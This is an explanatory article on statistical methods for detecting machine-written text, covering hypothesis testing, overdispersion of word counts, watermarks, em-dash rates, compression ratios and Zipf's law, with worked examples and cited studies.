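# Statistical Watermarks and Distributional Tests for Machine-Written Text

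## Treating a text as a statistical sample

Machine-text detection is the attempt to tell, from a text alone, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Many methods treat the text as a statistical sample. An analyst counts letters, words, punctuation marks or spelling mistakes and compares the counts with those of other texts. Watermarking is a separate approach in which the model's maker plants a pattern in the model's word choices and can test for it later. To judge whether the counting methods can show that a machine wrote a text, an analyst needs to know how language models produce text and how much writing varies from person to person.

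A language model writes in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text. Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, describe the usual rules for the draw. Always taking the most probable token gives repetitive prose. Drawing from the full vocabulary sometimes produces bad choices, because the many improbable tokens together hold a fair amount of probability. Popular compromises draw only from the k most probable tokens, or from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total.

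Choosing from a shortlist of likely tokens removes the rare choices that people sometimes make, which is one reason to expect machine text to carry a statistical trace. How strong that trace can be depends on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. Entropy is low when only one continuation is plausible, as after "the United States of", and a person and a machine will then write the same thing. It is high at the opening of a story, where differences between their habits can show.

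Training is another reason. Developers first train a base model to continue text of all kinds and then tune it to follow instructions, and the tuning appears to narrow its style. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports that instruction tuning widened the gap in predictability between human and model text in 18 to 20 of 22 comparisons. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned models of 2025 had a narrower vocabulary and less varied sentence constructions than human news writers. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which tuned models wrote present participial clauses ("leaving the door open") two to five times as often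 as people.

Random sampling alone does not guarantee a statistical trace, since a model whose probabilities exactly matched human usage would leave none. Where a model's probabilities do differ consistently from human usage, the differences form an unintended signature. A test that looks for this signature without the cooperation of the model's maker is called a passive test.

### From word lengths to the Federalist Papers

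People counted words to identify writers long before language models existed. Mendenhall (1887), in *The Characteristic Curves of Composition*, plotted how many words of each length a writer used per thousand, and likened the curve to the spectrum by which a chemist recognises an element. Passages with almost the same average word length could have different curves. Two consecutive thousand-word stretches of *Vanity Fair* averaged 4.507 and 4.508 letters per word, but their curves were plainly different, so a thousand words is evidently a noisy sample. Mendenhall thought that 100,000 words would be enough to establish a writer's curve, and that clearly different curves were better evidence against common authorship than matching curves were for it.

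Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, studied twelve *Federalist* papers, political essays from 1787–88, whose authorship was disputed between Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. Average sentence length was useless, at 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. Small words worked far better: Hamilton wrote "upon" about three times per thousand words, Madison about once in six thousand. From the rates of thirty words, they concluded that Madison was extremely likely to have written the disputed papers, though the evidence was weak for No. 55. Their problem was easier than detecting machine text because they had only two candidates, with some 94,000 words of undisputed Hamilton and 114,000 of undisputed Madison to learn from. A test for machine text has to compare a single document with the writing of everyone who uses the language.

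### Building a test

The procedure has changed little since. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) follow every step of it in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, so their detector can serve as the example.

The analyst first chooses a feature, which can be anything in a text that one can count or score. Good features stay steady when the topic changes. In the essays Mosteller and Wallace used, the rate of "war" ranged from zero to more than 14 per thousand words depending on the subject, and they regarded such words as dangerous. Zhou and colleagues use as their feature the score a specially tuned language model gives each token in context.

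The analyst also needs a reference corpus, a collection of texts used to estimate the human range, which is the spread of values that the feature takes across human-written texts. Zhou and colleagues gathered more than 370,000 texts in eight categories, including legislation, medicine and user reviews. They kept only datasets from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to exclude machine-written text.

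The analyst then combines the measurements into a test statistic, a single number to compare with a threshold. This detector takes the sum of the token scores, subtracts the sum expected if a model had drawn the tokens, and divides the difference by the standard deviation. High values suggest that a machine wrote the text.

To set the threshold, the analyst needs a null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject. In a passive test, the null hypothesis is that a human wrote the text, so the false positive rate is the share of human texts that the test flags as machine-written. The analyst chooses a tolerable rate and uses the reference corpus to find the matching threshold. Zhou and colleagues do this with a p-value, the probability of a score at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. They estimate it by adding one to the number of reference texts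 that score higher than the new text, then dividing by one more than the size of the corpus. With 999 reference texts and a chosen rate of 1%, the detector flags a new text only if no more than nine of them score higher. The method doesn't require human scores to follow any particular distribution, but it does assume that new human texts resemble those in the corpus.

A test's power is the share of machine-written texts that it correctly flags. A looser threshold raises both power and false positives. Analysts have to measure both on texts that were not used to build the test, because picking the best-performing words from a large pool favours words that did well by luck. In the simpler of Mosteller and Wallace's two analyses, the chosen words separated Hamilton from Madison by 6.9 standard deviations on the papers used to choose them, but by only 4.5 on papers set aside.

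Zhou and colleagues tested their detector first on held-out texts from their own eight categories, then on 2,000 human texts and 2,000 GPT-4 texts from RAID, an outside benchmark.

| Chosen false positive rate | Measured rate, own categories | Power, own categories | Measured rate, RAID | Power, RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0–2.7% | 83–99% | 0.7% | 45% |
| 5% | 0.7–6.7% | 93–99% | 5.0% | 78% |
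| 10% | 5.3–11.3% | 95–99% | 12.7% | 91% |

The false positive rate held up fairly well on outside data, but the test lost power. At the strict setting, it missed more than half of GPT-4's texts. The highest false positive rate in the 1% row was 2.7%, for news. The spacing of the reported figures suggests about 150 test texts per category, so 2.7% would be four articles where one or two were expected, too few to confirm or refute the promised rate of 1%.

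A threshold's false positive rate also holds only for texts similar to those used to set it, and a difference in length alone can change the rate. When the statistic is an average over tokens, short texts scatter more widely around the human mean, in proportion to one over the square root of their length. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean gives 1% false positives at full length. At half that length, the same threshold is only 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, and *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) estimates a false positive rate of about 5%, rising to 12% at a quarter of the length. This calculation assumes that the human mean doesn't change with length. In the paper's own data it fell from −3.46 per token at length 200 to −5.48 at length 10, so the actual error rate at a new length also needs to be measured.

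Subject matter causes a similar problem. *NormDetect* (2026) warns that a threshold with the right false-positive rate on pooled human documents can flag far more human writing in one section of a website, such as recipes or reviews, and checks each section separately on a second set of human texts. Zhou and colleagues keep a separate set of reference scores for each category and, when the category is unknown, report the largest of the eight p-values. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) states the general principle that "human" refers to a family of distributions, and that the false-positive rate that matters is the highest one in that family. This definition is reasonable but hard to apply, because nobody has a list of the distributions in the family.

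### Overdispersion: one word, six times

An invented example shows how much differences between writers matter. Suppose people use a certain word once per thousand words on average, and a 600-word text uses it six times. The expected count for a text of that length is 0.6, so judged by that average alone, six looks like strong evidence that a machine wrote the text.

If every writer uses the word at the same rate, and each use is independent of the others, the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k uses is e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!, where λ is the mean, here 0.6. The chance of six or more uses, found by summing over k ≥ 6, is about 0.000039, or 1 in 26,000.

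Some writers rarely use the word, while others are fond of it or have a topic that calls for it. If each text has its own rate, and the rates follow a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves for positive quantities), the counts across texts follow a negative binomial distribution. With mean μ and shape κ, its variance is μ(1 + μ/κ), whereas the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. A small κ means that rates differ widely between texts, and as κ grows, the distribution approaches a Poisson. With a mean of 0.6 and a shape of 0.5, the variance is 1.32 instead of 0.6. The mean is unchanged, but more texts don't use the word at all (67% against 55%) and more use it many times. The chance of six or more uses rises to about 1 in 120.

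So the same count, with the same average, is now about 200 times more likely. The cause is overdispersion, meaning more variation between texts than independent random draws would produce.

Real words behave this way, some strongly. Church and Gale, in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, compared two words that each occurred about 1,000 times in 85,432 Associated Press stories from 1989. If the words were scattered at random, "somewhat" would have appeared in about 1,007 stories and "boycott" in about 1,003. "Somewhat" appeared in 979, close to chance, but "boycott" appeared in only 676, because a story about a boycott repeats the word. *Deviance-style normalization for jointly overdispersed counts* (2026) reports overdispersed word counts in all three of its text collections, drawn from internet newsgroups and the Reuters newswire.

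Function words such as "an" and "upon" are spread more evenly than other words, but some still cluster. Mosteller and Wallace found that a Poisson distribution fitted Hamilton's use of "any" well, while "his" needed a negative binomial with a shape of 0.154, making it more uneven than the invented word above. An analyst who assumes a distribution with too little variance will mistake ordinary variation for evidence. For one Hamilton essay, switching from the negative binomial to the Poisson multiplied the odds by 22,000. *And Quiet Does Not Flow the Don* (2026), a study of another authorship dispute, found that the variance of sentence lengths was about six times the mean and that even the negative binomial was too simple.

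### Checking a thousand words

Analysts rarely test just one word chosen in advance. Suppose someone checks 1,000 words, all with the invented rate and shape, for six or more uses. On the negative binomial figures, an ordinary human text of 600 words will have about eight such words (1,000 × 0.0082). Even if the Poisson figures held, and each word had only a 1 in 26,000 chance of reaching six uses, roughly one human text in 26 would contain a word that did. The probability calculated for a word chosen in advance therefore doesn't apply to a word chosen because its count stood out.

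The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerable false positive rate by the number of checks. The limit for each of the thousand words must be 1 in 100,000 to hold the rate for the whole text at 1%. Under the Poisson distribution, seven uses of a word would cross that limit. Under the negative binomial, it takes 17 uses in 600 words, which hardly any text will have, human or machine-written, so the correction keeps false positives down but loses most of the test's power.

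Pooling weak evidence from many features usually works better. Mosteller and Wallace added up modest contributions from thirty words. Another method, higher criticism, tests whether a whole vocabulary yields more small p-values than chance would produce, so no single word has to stand out. *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Testing Authorship* (2019) applies it to the *Federalist* papers, among others. When features rise and fall together, as words on a shared topic do, pooling them counts the same evidence twice. Mosteller and Wallace estimated that they needed to cut the logarithm of their odds by about 9% to account for correlation between their words. They had screened out topical words beforehand, and a less careful selection could need a much larger cut.

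Checking many texts raises a similar problem. A teacher who runs 200 honest essays through a test with a 1% false positive rate should expect two false accusations. *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (2026) takes machine authorship as the null hypothesis, selects the texts that look human, and controls the expected share of machine-written texts among those selected.

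### Unusual texts and machine texts

The word's six-fold frequency supports only an outlier test, which checks whether a text falls outside the human range. A low p-value means that few human texts look like this one, but it doesn't measure how many machine texts do.

Deciding whether a human or a machine wrote a text requires a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed text is under one hypothesis than under the other. In the earlier example of the invented word, the chance that a human text contains exactly six uses is about 0.0040. Suppose a model uses the word at a steady rate of five per thousand words, so that a 600-word text has three on average. Its chance of producing exactly six is about 0.050, which makes that count about 13 times more probable from the model than from a human writer. Now suppose a model uses the word at the human average rate but with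 none of the human variation. Its chance of exactly six is about 0.000036, which makes the same count more than 100 times more probable from a human writer. The outlier test gives 1 in 120 in both cases. The second case matters in practice because researchers often find machine prose less varied than human prose.

The likelihood ratio is appealing because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test based on it has the greatest power of all tests with a given false positive rate. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) builds its detector on the lemma, and *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives an optimal statistic for machine-text detection in the same way. The guarantee holds when both distributions are known. The distributions of human and machine writing are not known, so every working detector uses estimates and loses some of the guarantee.

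The probability that a machine wrote a text depends on the initial odds as well as the likelihood ratio, because the final odds are the two multiplied together. Mosteller and Wallace illustrate this with the word "also", using simplified rates of 0.25 uses per thousand words for Hamilton and 0.5 for Madison. Four uses in a 2,000-word paper have a probability of 0.00158 at Hamilton's rate and 0.0153 at Madison's, a ratio of about 10 to 1 for Madison. A historian who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton would still favor Hamilton by about 100 to 1. In detection, the initial odds come from the base rate, the share of machine-written texts among all texts tested.

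An outlier test can also treat human text as the outlier. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, argue that human writing has no single distribution to learn, and that a limited sample cannot capture its diversity. They model only machine text, as a compact cluster, and classify whatever falls outside it as human. On one benchmark, the average distance between two human texts was 0.47, compared with 0.30 between two machine texts, which fits their view. Given one human and one machine text, one version of the detector ranked the human text as more likely to be human 98.3% of the time. The risk is instead that text from a model unlike those in the training data could also fall outside the cluster and pass as human, though Zeng and colleagues report strong results on models their detector had not seen.

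*Who Wrote This?* (2026) separates three easily confused tasks: judging whether a text resembles machine writing, establishing how it was produced, and vouching for its authorship, for example that a particular student wrote it under exam rules. Each needs its own kind of evidence. Word counts bear most directly on resemblance. To find out whether a student wrote an essay unaided, an examiner needs more evidence, such as drafts or a conversation about the work.

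### Signatures and watermarks

Strictly speaking, a statistical watermark is a pattern that someone deliberately put in a text for others to find. It comes with a key, a secret value that determines which word choices count as evidence of it. A pattern that no one planted for that purpose, such as frequent participial clauses, is a signature.

A watermark test follows the same procedure, but its null hypothesis is that the text is unrelated to the key. People write without knowing the key, so in a sound scheme their words agree with it only by chance, and the tester can calculate from the key's behaviour how often a given level of agreement would occur by chance. The calculation therefore depends little on the range of human writing, including its overdispersion, and the tester has little need for a reference corpus that represents everyone.

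However, the test detects only watermarked text, so a text that tests negative could have come from a person or another model. Zhou and colleagues point out that detection also relies on the particular hash function or random number generator that the model used while writing, which is often not public.

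## Letters, punctuation and compressibility

Letters are the simplest feature of a text to count. A letter test starts from a reference table that gives each letter's share of human writing. The analyst multiplies each share by the length of the new text to get an expected count, then combines the differences into a chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

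The sum runs over the 26 letters. Dividing by the expected count stops the common letters from dominating, since their counts vary more in absolute terms. The textbook p-value assumes that every letter is an independent draw from the table, in which case the statistic would average 25 and exceed 44.3 in only 1% of texts.

In an invented text of 3,000 letters, about 640 words, "e" makes up 13.5% of the letters, against 12% in the table. The expected count is 360 and the actual count is 405, so "e" adds 45²/360, or 5.6, to the statistic. If letters were drawn independently, the standard error of the percentage would be √(0.12 × 0.88 / 3,000), or 0.59 points. The 1.5-point gap is therefore 2.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one text in 90.

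But people choose whole words, so the letters in a text depend on its vocabulary. An article that mentions jazz ten times has at least 20 z's, while the expected count is about two if the reference table lists "z" at 0.07%. That one letter would add about 150 to the statistic. Topic and vocabulary therefore make letter counts overdispersed, as they do word counts. Suppose the underlying rate of "e" varies between human texts with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The two sources of variation then give a combined standard deviation of √(0.59² + 0.8²), or about 1.0 point. The same text is now only 1.5 standard deviations from the reference, and about one human text in eight is at least that far away.

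A longer text helps less than the textbook calculation suggests, because length reduces sampling noise but not the differences between texts. At 30,000 letters, that calculation would put the same percentage 8 standard errors from the reference, but the realistic figure is 1.8.

The full statistic has the same fault. The realistic variance for "e" is 2.8 times the textbook variance. If that held for every letter, the statistic would average about 70 on human texts, and roughly nine in ten of them would exceed the threshold that is supposed to flag only 1%. An analyst can avoid this by scoring many human texts and ranking the new one among them, as Zhou and colleagues do with their detector, but the test then loses most of its apparent sensitivity.

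Character entropy summarizes the same counts in one number, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each letter's share of the text. English has about 4.2 bits per letter, compared with 4.7 if all 26 letters were equally common. The extra e's in the invented text would lower the figure by only about 0.02 bits. Entropy also doesn't depend on which letters are common, so swapping the rates of "e" and "z" would leave it unchanged.

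### Shuffled words and shuffled letters

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how well a classifier can still identify which model wrote an answer when only the letters remain. They gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). They trained a neural network to identify the model behind each answer, using 10,000 answers per model, and tested it on 1,000 more from each. They then trained and tested new classifiers on altered versions of the answers, and did the same for four smaller instruction-tuned models and their base versions.

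| What the classifier saw | Five chat models | Four instruction-tuned models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Special characters removed | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words also shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters shuffled instead | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

For the chat models, removing punctuation, formatting symbols and extra spaces lowered accuracy by two points, and shuffling the words lowered it by another six. Shuffling the letters instead of the words lowered it by 56 points. Only letter shuffling destroys the words, so most of the signal lies in which words a model uses. When Sun and colleagues plotted letter frequencies for the five chat models, the curves almost coincided.

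An accuracy of 39.1% is still nearly twice chance. Some of that margin may come from the length of the answers, which shuffling doesn't change. But a network pretrained on ordinary text may process scrambled letters poorly, so a classifier designed for letter counts could do better.

The experiment tested how well classifiers can tell models from one another. It included no human texts, so it doesn't show how well letters would separate models from people. But it does show that two sources can differ greatly in vocabulary and hardly at all in letters. An analyst who counts only letters could therefore miss large differences between human and machine writing.

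The loss may be only two points because the words carry much of the same information as the punctuation and formatting. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues kept only markdown, a plain-text code in which asterisks mark bold type and hash signs mark headings, and replaced everything else with a placeholder. The classifier still identified the chat model 73.1% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, used no bold text or headings in many answers, while the other models used them more often.

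A user can easily remove these traces by deleting the formatting or asking for plain text. Asking for plain text lowered accuracy on the four instruction-tuned models only from 96.3% to 91.4%, so they could still be identified by their wording.

### The em dash

The em dash (U+2014) is the best-known punctuation mark associated with machine writing. Most keyboards have no key for it, but a model produces it as easily as a comma. In *em—ergence of the em—dash*, Czuma (2026) tested whether the mark had become more common on medRxiv, a preprint server for health research. The preregistered analysis covered 69,632 papers from 2020 to 2025 and counted those with at least one em dash in the Discussion section.

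The share with an em dash rose from 4.2% before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 11.6% afterwards. The yearly share stayed between 4.0% and 4.6% from 2020 to 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. It was 20.9% in the first four months of 2026.

Czuma tested the link with language models in two ways. The first was to split the papers from before ChatGPT at an arbitrary date, June 2021. The two groups differed by only 0.13 points, so em dashes were not already spreading. The second was to check Acknowledgments, which authors have little reason to polish. The share with an em dash rose from 0.22% to 0.46%, which Czuma reads as essentially no effect. But that share doubled, so a general change in typography may explain a small part of the rise in em dashes. Other common punctuation also became slightly more frequent over the period.

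American political writing changed at a similar time. For *the em—dash em—beds in Congress* (2026), Czuma counted dashes with no space on either side, a form that US press style avoids, in 146,239 press releases from members of Congress. Their frequency was stable from 2021 to 2024 and about doubled in 2025, including in the 224 offices that published every year. The result is exploratory because the study failed one of its registered checks. After cleaning, about 5% of releases still had a dash near the start, possibly left over from the header, and the plan allowed 2%. Staff changes after the 2024 election could also have contributed to the increase.

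### Why models use it

Freeburg (2026) proposes in *The Last Fingerprint* that models' habit of using em dashes comes from markdown. Training data includes a lot of markdown from sites such as GitHub and Stack Exchange, where dashes of various kinds mark list items and section breaks. On this account, models learn to use dashes as boundaries, and later tuning strengthens or weakens the habit. A model told to write plain prose then drops headings and bullet points but can keep the em dash, because it is also ordinary punctuation.

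To test the idea, Freeburg had twelve models write 1,000-word essays, with and without an instruction to avoid markdown. The instruction removed nearly all headings, lists and bold type. Its effect on em dashes varied widely:

| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words, no instruction | With instruction to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
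| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.23 (range 0.33–17.12) | |

GPT-4.1 fits the proposal well. In a further test, it used 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words even when told not to use any. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit it less well, since their dashes almost disappeared along with the formatting. There is also little evidence that models learn the habit before tuning. A base version of Llama 3.1 produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, well below the human average.

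Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to falsify, because it explains a high rate of em dashes by tuning that amplified the habit and a low rate by tuning that suppressed it. Rival explanations include the many em dashes in nineteenth-century books and human raters' preference for prose that sounds educated. The differences between models suggest that developers' tuning choices largely determine the final rate, whatever the habit's origin.

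Em dash rates have changed quickly in recent models. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study for the marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 machine-written articles on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers, and Claude Opus 5 used them at about the human rate. By October, an update to the study (Graphite, 2026) had found that Claude Opus 5.5 used them 99% less often than Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both used em dashes far less often than human writers did before ChatGPT.

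The rate of em dashes also depends on the type of text. According to IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model-comparison site Arena counted 15.2 em dashes per 1,000 words in Opus 5's chat replies and 0.8 in Opus 5.5's. So Opus 5 looked ordinary beside human articles, but its rate in chat was nearly five times Freeburg's human average.

### One mark as evidence about one text

*Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) reports that in May 2026 social media users accused Nike of using AI because a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner contained a dash. The post had 31 words, and at Freeburg's average human rate, about 10% of texts that short would contain at least one em dash. At GPT-4.1's rate, about 28% would, so a dash is roughly three times as probable from that model as from a human. At GPT-5.4's rate, only about 4% would, so the same dash would be evidence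 for a human writer. These figures are rough because they treat dashes as independent and apply rates from essays to an advertisement, but they show that whether a dash is evidence for AI or for a human can depend on the model.

An outlier test on dash frequency would do no better. The highest rate in a human essay was 17.12 dashes per 1,000 words. All twelve models Freeburg tested averaged less than that, and two used no dashes.

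The medRxiv papers allow a similar calculation with real documents. In 2025, 32.1% of the papers whose authors declared using AI had an em dash in the Discussion, against 19.9% of the rest. Finding a dash therefore multiplies the odds of declared use by 1.6. Only 3.6% of papers declared AI use, so a dash would raise the probability of a declaration to just under 6%. The papers without a declaration must include some whose authors used AI, so the dash is probably better evidence of actual use than of declared use.

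If the share of papers with an em dash had stayed at its old rate of about 4%, roughly four in five of the 2025 papers that have one would not. The dash would then be fairly strong evidence that a model was used on a paper from that year. But the calculation assumes that models caused the whole increase, and it can't distinguish a paper that a model wrote from one that it translated or tidied up. Czuma describes the em dash as an indicator for populations and explicitly not a detector for single papers.

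A writer can also delete every em dash with one search-and-replace, an editor can add them, and some software automatically converts double hyphens into dashes. Databases alter punctuation too. Czuma cites an audit in which PubMed, the main index of medical papers, preserved typographic punctuation in only about 0.6% of abstracts. The absence of dashes is therefore little help in determining a text's origin, and their presence is weak evidence unless the examiner knows the writer's earlier habits and which model the writer might have used.

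Comparisons of punctuation also need to allow for length. Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2026), in *TRIDENT AND SHAKTI*, report that machine-written Hindi texts contained 12 to 100 punctuation marks on average, against 3.5 in human texts. But the human texts averaged 29 words, while the machine texts averaged 115 to 773. The rates per word are similar, at about 0.12 marks for the human texts and 0.10 to 0.13 for the machine texts.

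### Compression as a test of repetition

A compression program such as gzip makes a file smaller without losing information. When a string of characters repeats, gzip replaces the later copy with a short pointer that gives the distance back to the earlier copy and its length. It then assigns shorter codes to the symbols that occur most often. Text with many repeated phrases, word endings or sentence patterns therefore compresses well.

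The test statistic is the compression ratio, which is the compressed size divided by the original size. If gzip reduces a 3,000-byte text to 1,500 bytes, the ratio is 0.5. A lower ratio means more repetition. Unlike letter counts, the ratio depends on the order of the characters. It also depends on length, because gzip has few earlier strings to copy in a short text.

In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) used gzip to compress continuations of the same passages written by people and by six models, two from the GPT-4o family and four from the Llama family. To make the comparison fair, they kept only texts of 466 to 489 words. Machine texts had a lower median compression ratio, which means they were more repetitive, though the two groups overlapped. Word entropy was broadly similar in the two groups, which suggests that they differed more in recurring sequences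 than in how evenly they used their vocabulary.

The gap between the human and machine ratios grew with text length. As the researchers added one sentence at a time, the human ratio levelled off, while the machine ratio continued to fall after about 20 sentences. A single paragraph would therefore provide little evidence for this test.

Hadad and colleagues also trained a classifier on the ratio together with other measures, including character entropy, vocabulary diversity and the distance between repeated words. It classified 93% of the texts correctly, but labelling every text "machine" would be correct about 86% of the time, because the collection has six machine texts for every human one.

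The classifier did worse on human texts, with an F1 score of 0.80 compared with 0.96 for machine texts. The F1 score combines how many texts of a class the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that class. Part of the gap arises because there were fewer human texts, so the same number of errors lowers their score more. The F1 score doesn't show the false positive rate, which is what matters to a writer suspected of using a machine.

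Results differed outside the controlled collection. Hadad and colleagues compared 9,279 Wikipedia pages with their counterparts in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia in which a model rewrites and expands Wikipedia's text. The machine-edited pages were more compressible. The gap was clearest at around 50 sentences and narrowed towards 500, perhaps because the model had mainly rewritten the opening parts. A classifier using the full set of measures reached 85% accuracy.

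In social media posts, the difference in compression was small and reversed, with machine posts slightly less compressible than human ones. The researchers compared 20,000 Reddit posts from before 2018 with 20,000 posts from Moltbook, a platform where AI agents write to one another. The gap narrowed after about 25 sentences. The researchers suggest that short, fragmented posts leave little room for repetition, and that prompts for casual conversation change the models' style. A threshold that treated high compressibility as a sign of machine writing would be slightly more likely to flag the human posts.

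The full set of measures still separated the two platforms with 88% accuracy. The two groups were equal in size, so guessing would have given 50%, which arguably makes this a stronger result than the 93% in the controlled collection. But the platforms also differ in subject matter, period and customs, and the classifier may have learned some of those differences as well as the difference between people and machines.

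## Word frequencies

Shuffling the letters of an answer mostly hid which model wrote it, but shuffling the words did not, so word counts should reveal more about the source than letter counts. An analyst can study the rates of particular words, or the overall shape of the distribution of word frequencies, regardless of which word has which frequency.

Zipf's law describes the shape. If an analyst ranks the words of a large text from most to least common, the frequency f of the word at rank r roughly follows

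f(r) ∝ r^(−α)

with α close to 1. The tenth most common word then appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. On a graph with logarithmic scales the law gives a straight line, and a larger α makes the line steeper, which means that the most common words take up more of the text.

Under Heaps' law, a text of n words contains about K·n^β different words, where K and β are constants and β is below 1. If β is 0.5, a writer needs four times as much text to double the vocabulary. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, cites an exception that J. M. Coetzee analysed in 1973: Samuel Beckett's *Lessness* uses 166 vocabulary items in its first half and adds none in its second.

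### The shape of the curve

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, compared the Zipf curves of human and machine text in nine datasets. For eight of them, Llama 3 rewrote every human document while keeping its meaning. The ninth, HC3, pairs people's answers to questions with ChatGPT's. The researchers fitted one exponent to the 2,000 most common words and another to all rarer words. Four of the nine datasets show the pattern:

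| Dataset | Common words, human | Common words, model | Rarer words, human | Rarer words, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE (forum answers) | 1.064 | 0.952 | 1.648 | 1.851 |
| HotpotQA (web and wiki text) | 0.921 | 0.896 | 1.423 | 1.479 |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 0.885 | 0.887 | 1.727 | 1.793 |
| HC3 (answers to questions) | 1.022 | 1.014 | 1.700 | 1.789 |

The model's curve was flatter for common words in every dataset except SCIDOCS, and steeper for rarer words in all nine. The models used common words more evenly and rarer words less. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern on the three datasets where Huang and colleagues tested them.

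The differences between human and model text are consistent but small compared with the variation among human texts. The exponent for rarer words ranged from 1.42 to 1.75 across the human datasets and was only 0.04 to 0.20 higher in the model versions. Llama 3's version of HotpotQA has a lower exponent than the human version of SCIDOCS, so an analyst who doesn't know the genre can't interpret the number. These exponents also come from collections of at least 25,000 documents, while a 1,000-word essay contains only a few hundred different words and never reaches rank 2,000.

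Phrases separate human and machine text more clearly than single words do. Massaro compared eight million words of human text with eight million words from various models. The frequency curves for single words look very similar, but those for three- and four-word phrases diverge because the models repeat their most common phrases more. "One of the most" appears 2,787 times in the machine text and 870 times in the human text. The ratio of different four-word phrases to all four-word phrases is 0.89 for the human text and 0.69 for the machine text.

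The single-word curves look more alike on the graph than they are. The fitted slope was −1.59 for the human text and −1.97 for the machine text, and the human text had 122,758 different words, while the machine text had 46,260. The slopes differed more for four-word phrases, where the machine slope was twice as steep as the human one. This fits the compression results, in which recurring sequences separated people from models better than word entropy did. Some of the repetition may come from how the collection was compiled, since giving many models the same prompts would also produce recurring phrases.

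A good fit to Zipf's law is no sign of a human author, because random typing produces one too. Berman (2025), in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, works through a case that George Miller and Benoit Mandelbrot raised in the 1950s. A typist hits keys at random, choosing the space with probability q and otherwise one of m equally likely letters. There are m^k possible words of length k, and the probability of each is proportional to ((1 − q)/m)^k. Short words are therefore the most common, and words of length k have ranks of around m^k. Turning this round, the word at rank r has a length of about ln r / ln m. Putting that length into the probability gives a power law, with

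α = 1 − ln(1 − q) / ln m

For random typing with 26 letters and a space 18% of the time, α is 1.06, almost exactly the human figure for common words in ANTIQUE. The vocabulary of the random text also grows more and more slowly, much as Heaps' law predicts. Other features, such as long runs of a single letter, would immediately show that the text was random. But human writing, language model output and random typing would all pass a test that checks only for Zipf's law.

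### Function words and characteristic words

Function words such as "the", "of" and "upon" have a mainly grammatical role, so their rates reflect habit more than topic. Characteristic words are those that one source uses much more often than another, whatever their grammatical role.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) looked for characteristic words in 37,760 computational linguistics papers by comparing those from 2020–2022 with those from July 2023 to the end of 2024. "Utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently" became more common, while "use", "good" and "then" declined. "Prompt" also rose and "embedding" fell, but this was because the field had switched to new methods.

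Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, so that they could study changes in style while the topics stayed the same. They based their ten prompts on what colleagues and students said they used. Almost all the words that shifted most in both comparisons were general vocabulary, which suggests that models caused the change in style.

Function words, which worked so well for Mosteller and Wallace, gave contradictory results here. Stopwords, a standard list of very common words, were more frequent in the later papers than in the earlier ones, but less frequent in the polished passages than in the originals. Style as a whole was also a weak guide to a paragraph's date. A statistical model using 24 features ranked a later paragraph above an earlier one only 65% of the time, though many of the later paragraphs were presumably written without machine help.

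### Counting different words

The type-token ratio measures lexical diversity by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. "The cat sat on the mat" has five different words out of six, a ratio of 0.83. By Heaps' law, the ratio for a text of n words is about K·n^(β−1), where K and β are constants and β is less than 1, so the ratio falls as a text gets longer.

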